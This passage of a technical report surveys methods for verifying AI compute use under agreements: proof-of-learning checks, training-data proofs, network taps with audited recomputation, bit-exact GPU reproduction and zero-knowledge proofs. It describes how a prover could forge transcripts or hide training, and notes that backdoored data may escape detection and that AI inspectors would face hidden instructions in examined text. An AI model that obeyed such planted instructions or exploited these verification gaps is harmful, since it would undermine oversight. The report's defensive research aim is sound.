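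The comparison shows that the task is not absurdly large, but the number of inspectors depends on Shavit's assumptions. Shavit set H at about 10^25, so the guarantee covers only runs above about 2 × 10^25. To cover every run above 10^25, the verifier would have to halve H and employ about 460 inspectors. The number of inspectors also grows in proportion to the number of chips, so 40 million chips of the same speed would need about 930 inspectors to cover runs above 2 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Shavit's figure covers only inspecting chips, not checking transcripts.

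### Proof-of-learning

Inspections are useful only if the verifier can recognise a false transcript. Repeating the entire run would take as much compute as the original, and the results would still differ slightly because small variations in the hardware's calculations build up over many steps.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) had already proposed a check that takes less compute, for a different purpose: settling who owns a model. Someone who trained the model can produce the checkpoints along the way, while a thief has only the final weights. The verifier confirms that the starting weights look random and picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps between the two, and measures how far the result is from the second. The pair passes if the distance is below a small tolerance, which allows for hardware variation.

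The scheme only had to stop forgeries that cost less than training the model. It distinguished four kinds, according to what the forger produces:

- an exact copy of the original proof
- a different but valid proof for the same model
- an invalid proof that passes the check anyway
- a valid proof for a slightly altered model

Other researchers soon found ways to forge proofs that passed verification. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes forged proofs with at least one step that honest training could not have produced, and links them to the verifier's need for an efficient check. A verifier who repeats only part of a run can miss a false step in the rest.

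Checking a government or an AI company is even harder. Such a prover has the true transcript of a real training run, which gives it more information for a forgery than a thief has. Shavit adds that the prover might willingly spend twice the cost of the run to hide it. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could partly address this by accounting for nearly all of the prover's chip time, which would leave little for producing a forgery.

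### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) adapted the idea to a prover who wants to hide what data it used. In their terms, a transcript must be faithful, meaning that the declared training leads from each checkpoint to the next. It must also be unique, meaning that the prover can't find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights.

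For uniqueness, they make the random seed depend on the data. The prover hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together, adds a random number of its own and hashes the result:

seed = hash(hash(d1) + hash(d2) + … + hash(dn) + random number)

Here "+" means joining end to end. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one character of one document produces a completely different order, so the prover cannot choose data to suit the weights the model will have when it trains on that data. The verifier can recompute the seed from the hashes alone.

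For faithfulness, they use a side effect of training. A model predicts text better just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. They measure this memorization of an item d by a model with weights W as:

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

Loss is the size of the model's prediction errors. In an honest transcript, M is highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on d. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. The test only requires running the model, which takes less compute than training it. A sample of 1% of the data is enough. Together with the check on the seed, the test uses about 1.3% of the original training compute.

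Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of text) and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then tried several kinds of false transcript.

| False claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Two separate runs were one continuous run | The weights jumped at the join, and memorization of earlier data stopped abruptly |
| Training produced checkpoints that were really averages of two others | The memorization pattern was missing |
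| The model trained on all the declared data, when it had skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The memorization test distinguished even the smallest omission from an honest segment |
| The model trained on nothing else, when one segment had 50% extra text or 5% extra code | The memorization test found nothing, but the weights changed by an unusual amount, and repeating the segment exposed the difference |

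These are promising results from a very small model. By the common estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the GPT-2 run used about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 15 million times less than a 10^26 FLOP run. Choi and colleagues also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. Memorization was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but appeared weaker towards the end of training.

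### What the checks can miss

Choi and colleagues do not claim that their tests are provably secure. The tests would miss a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments, so they cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). They could also miss small direct changes to the weights. A developer who combined these methods might defeat tests that work against each one separately.

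Random checks are likely to miss small changes. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns 60 at random, it has a 95% chance of finding a false segment when 5% of them are false, but only a 6% chance when just one is. Random checks therefore suit rules about the total size of a run better than bans on particular data, since a large amount of hidden training would affect many segments, while a small forbidden dataset might fit in one.

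The prover's training code is another weak point, because it may not do what it appears to. Baker and colleagues propose that the code should have to follow the standard form of gradient descent, the usual method of training:

new weights = old weights + u(gradients so far)

The gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and u is a simple rule for turning gradients into an update. The verifier could calculate some gradients with its own code and compare them with the prover's. It could also require the prover to reproduce values from inside the model, or check that performance improves with computation at the expected rate. Each requirement makes forgery harder, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination would be enough.

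The verifier does have one advantage, which is that the prover has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will use. Shavit suggests keeping some of the tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods. If the prover stored its transcripts, the verifier could also apply tests that did not exist at the time of the run, so the prover would have to worry about future methods too.

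### Later versions of the check

Newer proposals change when the check takes place and how much the developer has to store. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer combines the hashes of the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the training data) into one short value and publishes it. After that, a public source of randomness, such as the next block of a blockchain, determines which segments the verifier will repeat. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, so it never stores more than one epoch of checkpoints plus the segments already drawn. This helps less with language models trained for only one epoch. The GPT-2 run above covered slightly less than one epoch, so its developer would have had to keep every checkpoint until the end.

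*PoTS* ("proof-of-training-steps", 2025) checks a training run while it is under way. An auditor trains its own copy of the model and compares it with the original at the same steps. To decide how much difference to allow, the auditor first measures how far honest runs drift apart by chance. This could reveal a backdoor in time to stop the run, but the auditor has to do some training of its own.

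*Training Witnesses* (2026) has the developer produce a running record, or "tape", that a verifier can check in a single pass, using an amount of memory that does not grow with the length of the run. Checking is meant to take substantially less work than repeating the training, though the work still grows in proportion to the run. The paper supports this with experiments rather than a proof.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) assumes a rational prover, who cheats only when they expect to gain from it. This assumption suits the paper's setting, in which people earn rewards for doing useful computation. It is less reliable for a state, which might value a secret model far more than any saving in computation.

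### What has changed since 2023

Shavit's examples were models such as GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM. All three were dense models, in which every weight is used to process every token, and the computation that mattered was one long pre-training run on a fixed dataset. Developers now do more of their training after pre-training, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training data. The prover can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet, so Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their method. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data instead, but have not tested this.

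A second assumption was that firmware could find the weights in a chip's memory, even though different programs store them in different places. Shavit proposed logging the compiled program along with the snapshot, so that inspectors could work out the location later, or having a trusted server approve the program in advance. Neither is easy if the prover disguises the weights, an open problem that workload certificates also face.

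The design also had to exempt some chips, because AI chips can run climate models and other scientific software, and Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish these jobs from training. The exempt chips would run without the logging firmware, so the guarantee would apply only to the rest. If a prover with a million H100s could exempt a tenth of them, it would have enough unlogged chips for the 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier. Exempting small data centres is no longer safe either. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites with about 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together.

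Baker and colleagues would replace the blanket exemption with separate checks. A prover could move scientific work to chips poorly suited to AI, or let the verifier repeat part of it. A physics simulation, for example, produces a series of saved states much like a model's checkpoints, and the verifier can recompute the steps between two of them.

Later designs, such as workload certificates, record whole jobs instead of occasional snapshots of the weights. Snapshots remain useful as an independent check, because a forged transcript would have to match weights saved at times the prover did not choose. In Scher and Thiergart's account of FlexHEG, the secure processor beside the AI chip could save these snapshots and compare them with the declared workload, so the verifier would not have to rely on the AI chip's own firmware.

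## Recording cluster traffic and recomputing samples of it

Attestation reports and snapshots come from the AI chip or its firmware, so the verifier has to trust hardware in the prover's building. Another approach records the data on the cables that connect the chips to the outside world, without modifying the chips. A device called a network tap copies this traffic and sends the verifier hashes of it. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. For each one, the prover has to produce the original data inside a closed facility, where computers repeat the computation and check that the result matches.

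Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives the most complete description of this approach, though it does not cover hidden data centres. It assumes that rivals such as the United States and China could not build a complex processor that both would trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

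Each side therefore uses its own processors to check the other's. The parts that both must trust are physical, such as enclosures and optical components. The most important is the fibre splitter, which joins the glass cores of optical fibres so that the same signal travels down two cables. It has no logic in which someone could hide a trick, and inspectors can examine it under a microscope. By using existing parts, Cankaya aims to make the system deployable in weeks or months, compared with years for new chip hardware. The target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

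### One request, from arrival to audit

Suppose a customer sends a question to a model on a monitored group of servers. The system first records the traffic:

1. The question arrives over a tapped cable, and the answer leaves over the same one. The tap receives both as part of a continuous stream of bytes, mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and administrators' remote sessions.
2. The tap divides the stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, and hashes each group. It does not interpret the contents, and its logic is fixed in hardware, which leaves attackers very little to work with.
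3. The hashes leave over a fibre with a splitter, so the prover and the verifier receive the same signal. Both store the hashes and note when they arrived.
4. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the results match. This assures the prover that the tap, which the verifier relies on, has sent out nothing except hashes.
5. The prover keeps the original data, or enough information to regenerate it exactly. It also writes a manifest, which lists the question, answer or file that each series of hashes belongs to.

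The verifier now has only commitments, and it may never ask about this question. If it does, perhaps months later, the audit goes as follows:

6. The verifier names the hashes it has chosen, over a one-way link into the closed facility.
7. The prover supplies the data behind those hashes, the matching part of the manifest, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
8. Computers in the facility reassemble the question and answer and check them against the hashes and the manifest.
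9. The computers run the declared model on the question and compare the result with the recorded answer.
10. They check the job against the agreed rules, for example by looking up the model on a list of approved ones.
11. They compare their conclusions. If these agree, a short result goes to both sides. When there is no problem, it might contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

An audit can fail in three ways. If the data is missing or does not match its hash, the prover fails the audit outright. If the repeated computation gives a different answer from the original, the prover may have made a false declaration or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers' results differ from one another, no result leaves the facility and the two sides have to investigate.

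Nobody has settled how such an investigation would work. A random hardware error and a treaty violation can produce the same mismatch. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, but that deterrence would weaken if the prover could dismiss every mismatch as a fault. The parties would need to test how often equipment fails when nobody is cheating, and agree in advance how much more the prover must disclose at each stage of a dispute.

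The audit also depends on the tapped cables being the only way for data to enter or leave the cluster. The parties would have to monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch, and whether the servers give off unusual radio or sound signals. The prover would also have to account for nearly all outgoing traffic, much of which has nothing to do with running or training models. Cankaya lists whether this is feasible as an open question.

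### The closed evaluation environment

The audit facility handles the prover's model weights and its customers' data. In Cankaya's preferred version, it consists of three small clusters inside the prover's data centre. One is trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They use different hardware and software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all three. Splitters send the same inputs to each cluster, and a result leaves only if the outputs match. The facility might fit in three server racks, which would be much easier to guard than an entire data centre.

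Shavit's "trusted cluster", described in the previous section, serves a similar purpose but requires both sides to trust the same machines, whereas here each side has to trust only its own.

Even that is difficult for the powerful chips needed to run a large model. Cankaya therefore divides the work between two machines. A small, simple computer holds the prover's claimed result and sends only the inputs to a fast AI chip that nobody needs to trust. The AI chip computes a result from those inputs, and the simple computer compares it with the claimed result. A compromised AI chip could not fake a match because it never receives the claimed result.

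One precedent from nuclear arms control is CIVET, a system that analysed radiation readings from warheads and gave inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" answer. The AI version would have to run far more complicated software without leaking anything, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits to the verifier could matter. A failed audit also reveals a little information, so the parties would agree on a maximum number of faults.

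Looking up a model on a list is mechanical, but it is harder to decide whether an answer was part of, say, a fraud or a covert influence campaign. Cankaya suggests using AI systems as inspectors, although they would have to resist instructions hidden in the text they examine.

### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole data centre. Its Secure Gateway Device would monitor the point where the data centre's internal network meets the outside world, whereas the system overview would place taps around pods of a few hundred AI chips each.

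Besides copying traffic, the device replaces the parts of each packet's header that a sender can normally choose, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both measures make it harder to hide messages in the traffic. The replacement values must be random and outside either side's control, so each side commits to a number, both then reveal their numbers, and the device uses a combination of the two. The device also hashes the packets' contents for the verifier.

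The parties have to decide how many packets each hash covers. Suppose a hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two consecutive answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To answer a challenge on that hash, the prover has to supply both questions and reproduce all 150 packets exactly. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more computation to repeat for each challenge.

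Very small groups would also endanger privacy, because the verifier could guess a short text and check whether its hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could find any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens in under a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing about 100 packets together.

Storage would be affordable, by their estimate. They assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with every token sent separately in a 200-byte message:

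- The cluster sends out 100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes, or 40 gigabytes a second.
- Over a year this comes to about 1,260 petabytes.
- At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, the drives cost about €22.5 million.

That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and the estimate is deliberately high. Sending several tokens in each message or compressing the data would greatly reduce this figure. The taps themselves would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's upfront cost, according to Cankaya in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

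However, the device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, and 40 gigabytes a second (320,000 megabits) is roughly 8,000 times that. Cankaya and colleagues note that other researchers have built hardware that cleans traffic at 100,000 megabits a second, and that a data centre could use many devices in parallel. Nobody has yet combined these parts or tested them against a determined attacker.

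A tap at the edge of the data centre also misses work that stays inside. The design is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving. Showing that no hidden work took place requires other methods, such as the tally of chip-hours described earlier.

### How many records to check

The verifier cannot repeat everything the prover does, but a small sample can reveal widespread cheating. Suppose it checks a random share q of all records, and the prover has falsified k of them. Each false record escapes with a probability of 1 − q, so the probability of catching at least one is:

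1 − (1 − q)^k

If the verifier checks one record in a thousand (q = 0.1%), it has a 63% chance of catching a prover with 1,000 false records and a 90% chance with 2,300.

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n records, the probability of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
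|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The second formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a verifier needs no more checks for a large cluster than for a small one if it is looking for the same share of false records.

The drawback is that the same share of a larger total means more false records. Cankaya uses the example of a 200,000-GPU fleet that handles 17 billion requests a day. If 0.1% of its records (17 million) were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only 1,000 were false, the same 3,200 checks would have about a 0.02% chance. Sampling is therefore as weak against rare violations here as it is with training transcripts.

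Both formulas apply only to records the taps have captured. They also assume that recomputing a false record always exposes it. This requires an honest computation to give the same result every time, but results on GPUs often appear to vary.

### Why GPU results differ

Computers round numbers after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the second 0.4 gives the same result, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

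A GPU divides long sums into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel and then combines the results. Dividing or combining them differently can change the rounding very slightly. This can occasionally change which token a model chooses, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that the order of addition is usually fixed but depends on conditions that the person repeating the work may not know, such as the type of GPU, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the GPU processes together). Different GPUs also use different approximations for functions such as exponentials. Anyone who reproduces all these conditions will get the same answer.

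The other cause is true randomness. Some programs use "atomic" additions, which add each piece to the total as soon as it is ready. The order then depends on small variations in timing, so nobody can reproduce it reliably.

### Recomputing to the last bit

Cankaya tested the first explanation on rented NVIDIA GPUs with two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families. Under fixed conditions, repeated runs gave results that were identical to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type.

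The exceptions were some models whose weights had been compressed into integers, including Kimi-K2-Thinking. Cankaya traced the differences to atomic additions in particular software. For example, one compressed version of Qwen 3 8B gave identical results with one piece of software and varying results with another.

Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs, changed the values inside a Qwen model by 1–5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 made no difference on the A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. Changing the batch size usually affected the results. The content of the other requests in the batch never did, so the prover can have one request checked without revealing other customers' requests.

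From these results, Cankaya concludes that the prover has to record five things:

- the type of GPU
- the exact model weights
- how the work was divided among the chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom parts
- the batch size at each step

If the model samples its words partly at random, the verifier also needs the random seed. Only the batch size changes constantly while the model runs, and recording it adds one whole number per step.

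The verifier may not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates each rounding step of an NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. For one of the model's two main kinds of block, the program's results were identical to those of the A100, L40, L40S and H100 GPUs. For the more complicated attention blocks, it correctly predicted all 71 million values compared in a test on 4,000 tokens of text. A state could therefore check work done on American chips without trusting or owning any.

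The imitation is slower than a GPU, but checking only a sample keeps the total computation manageable. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP for a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do this in a day without imitating the GPU, and that imitating it would take at least ten times as many.

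Exact matching will also often reveal a false declaration about the hardware, software or batch size, since the rounding depends on all three. It can miss a false batch size, because some batch sizes produce identical results, especially when the model is reading a long prompt.

These experiments do not show that the method works for the most advanced systems. Most frontier models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model processes each token. These models gave repeatable results on GPUs, but the imitation program does not yet support them. The program also supports only NVIDIA chips, and on Hopper GPUs it cannot yet reproduce some of NVIDIA's proprietary software for short texts.

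### Accepting small differences

A verifier could instead accept results that are close enough to the recorded ones. Cankaya describes one such method, DiFR, which repeats a recorded computation and uses statistics to judge whether the declared model could have produced the output. It can detect, for example, that the prover used a more heavily compressed version of the model. The verifier can process the question and the recorded answer together, which is faster than regenerating the answer one token at a time.

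This approach requires less record-keeping and can work with software that is not fully repeatable. But the parties have to choose a tolerance, and making it stricter to catch more false claims also raises more false alarms about honest work. Cankaya and colleagues consider the unexplained variation within the tolerance to be the largest remaining gap in their design, because it could conceal information leaving the data centre.

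Exact matching does not require anyone to choose a tolerance, so it would be the better option for rivals verifying each other if it can be made to work at scale. A domestic regulator might find a statistical check sufficient.

### The burden on lawful work

AI companies often update their software to make their models faster and cheaper to run. They could reasonably object to a rule that froze this software so that a verifier could repeat their computations. They might also have to give up fast programs that use atomic additions.

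Cankaya's main reply is that the prover can still change its software and only has to record it. The GPU tests used the standard programs without special settings for repeatability. Atomic additions are now rare in software for running models, so few companies would have to replace much of it.

A stricter option is "batch-invariant" software, which gives the same result whatever the batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% in work by Thinking Machines Lab, which is at the top of the range that Petrie and Aarne thought developers might accept. DeepSeek says that the overhead in its V4 models is minimal, but this is the company's claim about its own software. Batch-invariant software also removes evidence of the batch size from the results, so the verifier would have to check the batch size in some other way.

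The record-keeping approach resolves much of the objection, but it shifts some of the work to the verifier. Each software update can change the order of addition, and the verifier then has to get the new version or extend its imitation program. The prover has to keep every old version for as long as the verifier may challenge records made with it. Large AI companies use private software that outsiders have not tested in this way, so the burden on them is unknown.

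### Amodo's pilot

The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, so it will test statistical checking rather than exact matching. Amodo's description of the pilot, written after late July 2026, gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs.

Amodo is also working on how to design the taps and hash packets. It has published early results on related tools that a later section covers. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* reports tests of clearing the memory of a tray of H200s. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentions a prototype that limits the speed of connections between trays.

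A single rack is a reasonable place to start, because Cankaya and colleagues expect a larger inference cluster to need mostly more of the same equipment. A single rack would reveal much less about training, where thousands of chips work on the same job.

### Training and the links that taps miss

Both designs suit inference better than training. A pod of a few hundred chips can answer questions on its own, so the tapped cables carry the questions and answers that identify its work. The much faster links between chips inside a server or pod have no taps, so the verifier has to infer what happened there by repeating the computation.

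In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange numerical updates. Cankaya describes two ways to monitor a training cluster. The parties could tap only the cluster's outside connections, which would leave the exchanges between chips unrecorded. Or they could tap the internal network, which carries far more data. Recording everything would probably be impractical, so the taps would record links at random times that the prover could not predict.

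It is not yet clear whether a cluster's internal links can be tapped on existing equipment. A splitter diverts part of the light in a fibre, and these links run at such high speeds that the remaining signal may be too weak to read reliably. Amodo is studying the problem. Cankaya expects that taps inside data centres would have to be introduced in phases.

Recomputing training is also untested. Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, and some common training software uses atomic additions, which can run in a different order each time and so give slightly different results. Repeatable alternatives exist, and DeepSeek's report suggests that developers of frontier models already prefer them because they make training more stable and errors easier to trace. If a whole training step could be repeated exactly, checks such as proof-of-learning would no longer need the tolerance they now allow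 for hardware variation.

If training were spread across several data centres, the updates would pass through the taps at the edge of each site, but the Secure Gateway Device's storage estimate covers only text sent to customers. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes, as much data as that text traffic produces in 50 seconds. Storing the updates might therefore be affordable if the sites exchanged them infrequently. However, to repeat a training step, the verifier would need matching records from every site that took part, and a site without taps would leave a gap.

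## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Recomputation requires the prover to bring its weights and data into a closed facility and trust that nothing leaks out. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that facility, because the prover produces the proof on its own machines. The verifier can check it in seconds and learns only that the proved statement is true. The guarantee rests on cryptography, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. But producing a proof takes far more computation than the work being proved.

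### A two-step example

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w × x for an input x. If y is the correct answer, one training step is:

new w = w − 0.1 × (w × x − y) × x

Suppose a developer starts with w = 1 and trains on two secret examples. The first (x = 2, y = 6) changes w to 1.8, and the second (x = 1, y = 3) changes it to 1.92. Each update takes five operations, so the run takes 10, which is under the legal limit of 12.

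The developer publishes hashes of the starting weight, the examples and the final weight, each hashed with a secret random number so that nobody can guess the contents. It then proves that it knows numbers that match these hashes, and that applying the published rule to them gives the final weight in fewer than 12 operations. The verifier never sees the weights or the examples. If the developer had also trained on a third example, the final weight would be different, and the two declared steps would not lead to it.

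To build the proof, the prover writes each operation as an equation between hidden numbers and commits to those numbers. The verifier then tests the equations with random challenges, which a false value will almost certainly fail.

The rule is public in this example. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training can hide the data and the model but usually reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

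### Earlier systems

The first proofs of training covered very simple models. A 2023 system proved one training pass of logistic regression, a basic statistical method, in 72 seconds, but the proof was 350 megabytes, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). *zkDL* (2023) extended such proofs to a neural network with more than 10 million parameters. The table adds later results collected in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

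| System | What it proved | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* (2023) | One training step of an image classifier | Over 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen (2024) | One training step of an image classifier | 10 million | About 15 minutes |
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass of inference on 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 2 to 4 minutes |

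VeriLoRA covers a type of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights fixed. It reports that proving a training step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Xia and colleagues measured a ratio of 5,000 to 11,100 for a model with 7 billion parameters. These figures are not directly comparable because the hardware and the proof methods differ.

Much of this overhead comes from intermediate results, since the proof has to account for every value the model computes. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the related data take up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory. The prover can run on a single GPU only by processing one layer at a time.

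The fastest reported speed comes from a vendor, Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens a second from Gemma 4 31B on one H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the company labels these benchmarks "alpha" and ran them on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens. The claim has not been peer reviewed and covers only inference.

These methods are far from able to prove every step of a frontier training run. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues, that doing so would multiply the compute needed for training by about 500,000. At that rate, a cluster that trained a model in 90 days would need more than 120,000 years to prove the run.

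Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by instead proving how the finished model scores on a test. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the committed model's score. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such proofs could support a rule that models must pass a safety test, but they don't show how much compute the developer used for training.

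### The Peigné, Nguyen and Wang design

Peigné and colleagues argue that the high estimate reflects how researchers have built proofs so far, and that it is not a fundamental limit. In their design, the prover commits to the whole run but proves only a random sample of it. The process has six steps:

1. Before training, the prover publishes one hash covering the dataset, the starting weights and a specification of the training procedure. The specification lists the model's operations, the number format, the order of additions and the way the chips divide the work. It stays private, which protects the model's architecture.
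2. The verifier picks random items from the committed dataset. The prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification. This ties the hash to a real computation.
3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step. The prover publishes these hashes as a hash chain.
4. A network tap, or a network card with attested firmware, hashes the traffic between servers. Without this outside record, the prover could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place.
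5. Once part of the chain is final, the verifier reveals a random number that it committed to before training. This number determines which steps, layers and individual values it will check.
6. The prover reloads the saved weights, repeats the selected work on its own chips and feeds the results into a public proof program. The program confirms that they match the hashes and recomputes the selected values.

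The hashes form Merkle trees. To build one, the prover hashes every item, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. It can later show that an item belongs to the tree by supplying one hash per level, so a proof for a tree of a billion items needs only about 30 hashes.

To enforce a compute limit, each proof would also carry a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + FLOP in step t

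A proof passes only if the total FLOP is below a limit that the prover declared in advance. The FLOP count for each step comes from the specification, so the total is reliable only if the unchecked steps also followed the specification.

Peigné and colleagues describe several ways to detect an understated compute total. The weights of a larger model would not fit the committed tree. Extra training steps would produce more exchanges between servers than the prover had declared, and the tap would count them. If the prover had trained on twice the declared data, seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of revealing it. For a 10% excess, the verifier would need 49 checks to have the same chance. Peigné and colleagues estimate that proofs for a compute limit alone would cost $15,000–25,000 per run. But the total covers only the declared run, so it would not include a second run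 on other chips.

### Checking the chip's own arithmetic

Most earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers before proving anything. Using whole numbers allows a shortcut for checking matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in training. To check that A × B = C, the verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and test whether A × (B × r) = C × r. This takes much less work than repeating the multiplication.

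The shortcut does not work reliably on the floating-point numbers GPUs use. The two sides of the test add these numbers in different orders, which can produce different rounding errors, so the test can reject a correct result. A proof about the converted model also describes a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

Peigné and colleagues would therefore write the chip's rounding rules into the proof. They split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, all whole numbers, and use equations to describe how the chip combines them. Each multiplication and addition together take about 90 equations. Checking all the matrix multiplications in one training step of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, would take about 5.5 × 10^18 equations.

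Sampling reduces this to about 2.6 × 10^13. For most of the large tables of numbers that a step produces, the program recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen values. If at least 1% of the values in a table are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20. To get the same assurance when only 0.1% are wrong, the program would have to check ten times as many values.

### Measurements and estimates

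Nobody has built or measured the complete system. For a whole training workload, only the overhead of making training repeatable to the last bit has been measured.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeatable | 1.6–8.2% more time | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised software |
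| Total overhead on training | About 2–10% | Estimate for a 405-billion-parameter model |
| Proving one full step | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about $14,000 | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
| Proving a varied sample of a run | About $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million budget | Calculated from the same assumption |
| Time to a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimate |

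The measured overhead grew with the length of the training text, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. Large runs also split individual layers across the GPUs in a server. The repeatable settings that Peigné and colleagues tested for this reduced the bandwidth between those GPUs by 64–89%. They propose writing new software to avoid the loss, but have not measured the effect on a whole run. For hashing, they put the overhead of a simpler program at 1.6–3.3%, so the lower figure depends on further optimisation.

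The proving costs are less certain. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that their assumed speed may be optimistic, and the number of equations per operation could be from 50 to 150. But even several times $326,000 would be a small part of a $100 million budget.

That sum would pay for 10,610 challenges, most of which check a single operation. Even if each challenge fell on a different step of a 100,000-step run, the chance of landing on one particular false step would be only about 10%. The other sampling methods have the same weakness.

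Storage also limits what the verifier can check. One copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes, so keeping the weights from the last 100 steps requires 81 terabytes. To answer a challenge about any step in a 100,000-step run, the prover would need either 81 petabytes of storage or the ability to replay training exactly from earlier checkpoints.

The riskiest part of the plan is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change. *zkDL* and VeriLoRA have proved it using whole-number arithmetic. Nobody has proved it for a language model using the chip's own arithmetic, and Peigné and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force them to redesign the protocol. They also have to match the bytes on the network cables to the values inside the model, which current communication software does not make easy.

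As with recomputation, a hardware fault could look like cheating. Peigné and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 undetected calculation errors in a run of this size.

### What the design leaves out

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models in a single data centre. It does not yet cover:

- Mixture-of-experts models. The parts of the model that process each token are selected during training, so the specification cannot list the exact computation in advance. The prover would have to commit to these selections as well.
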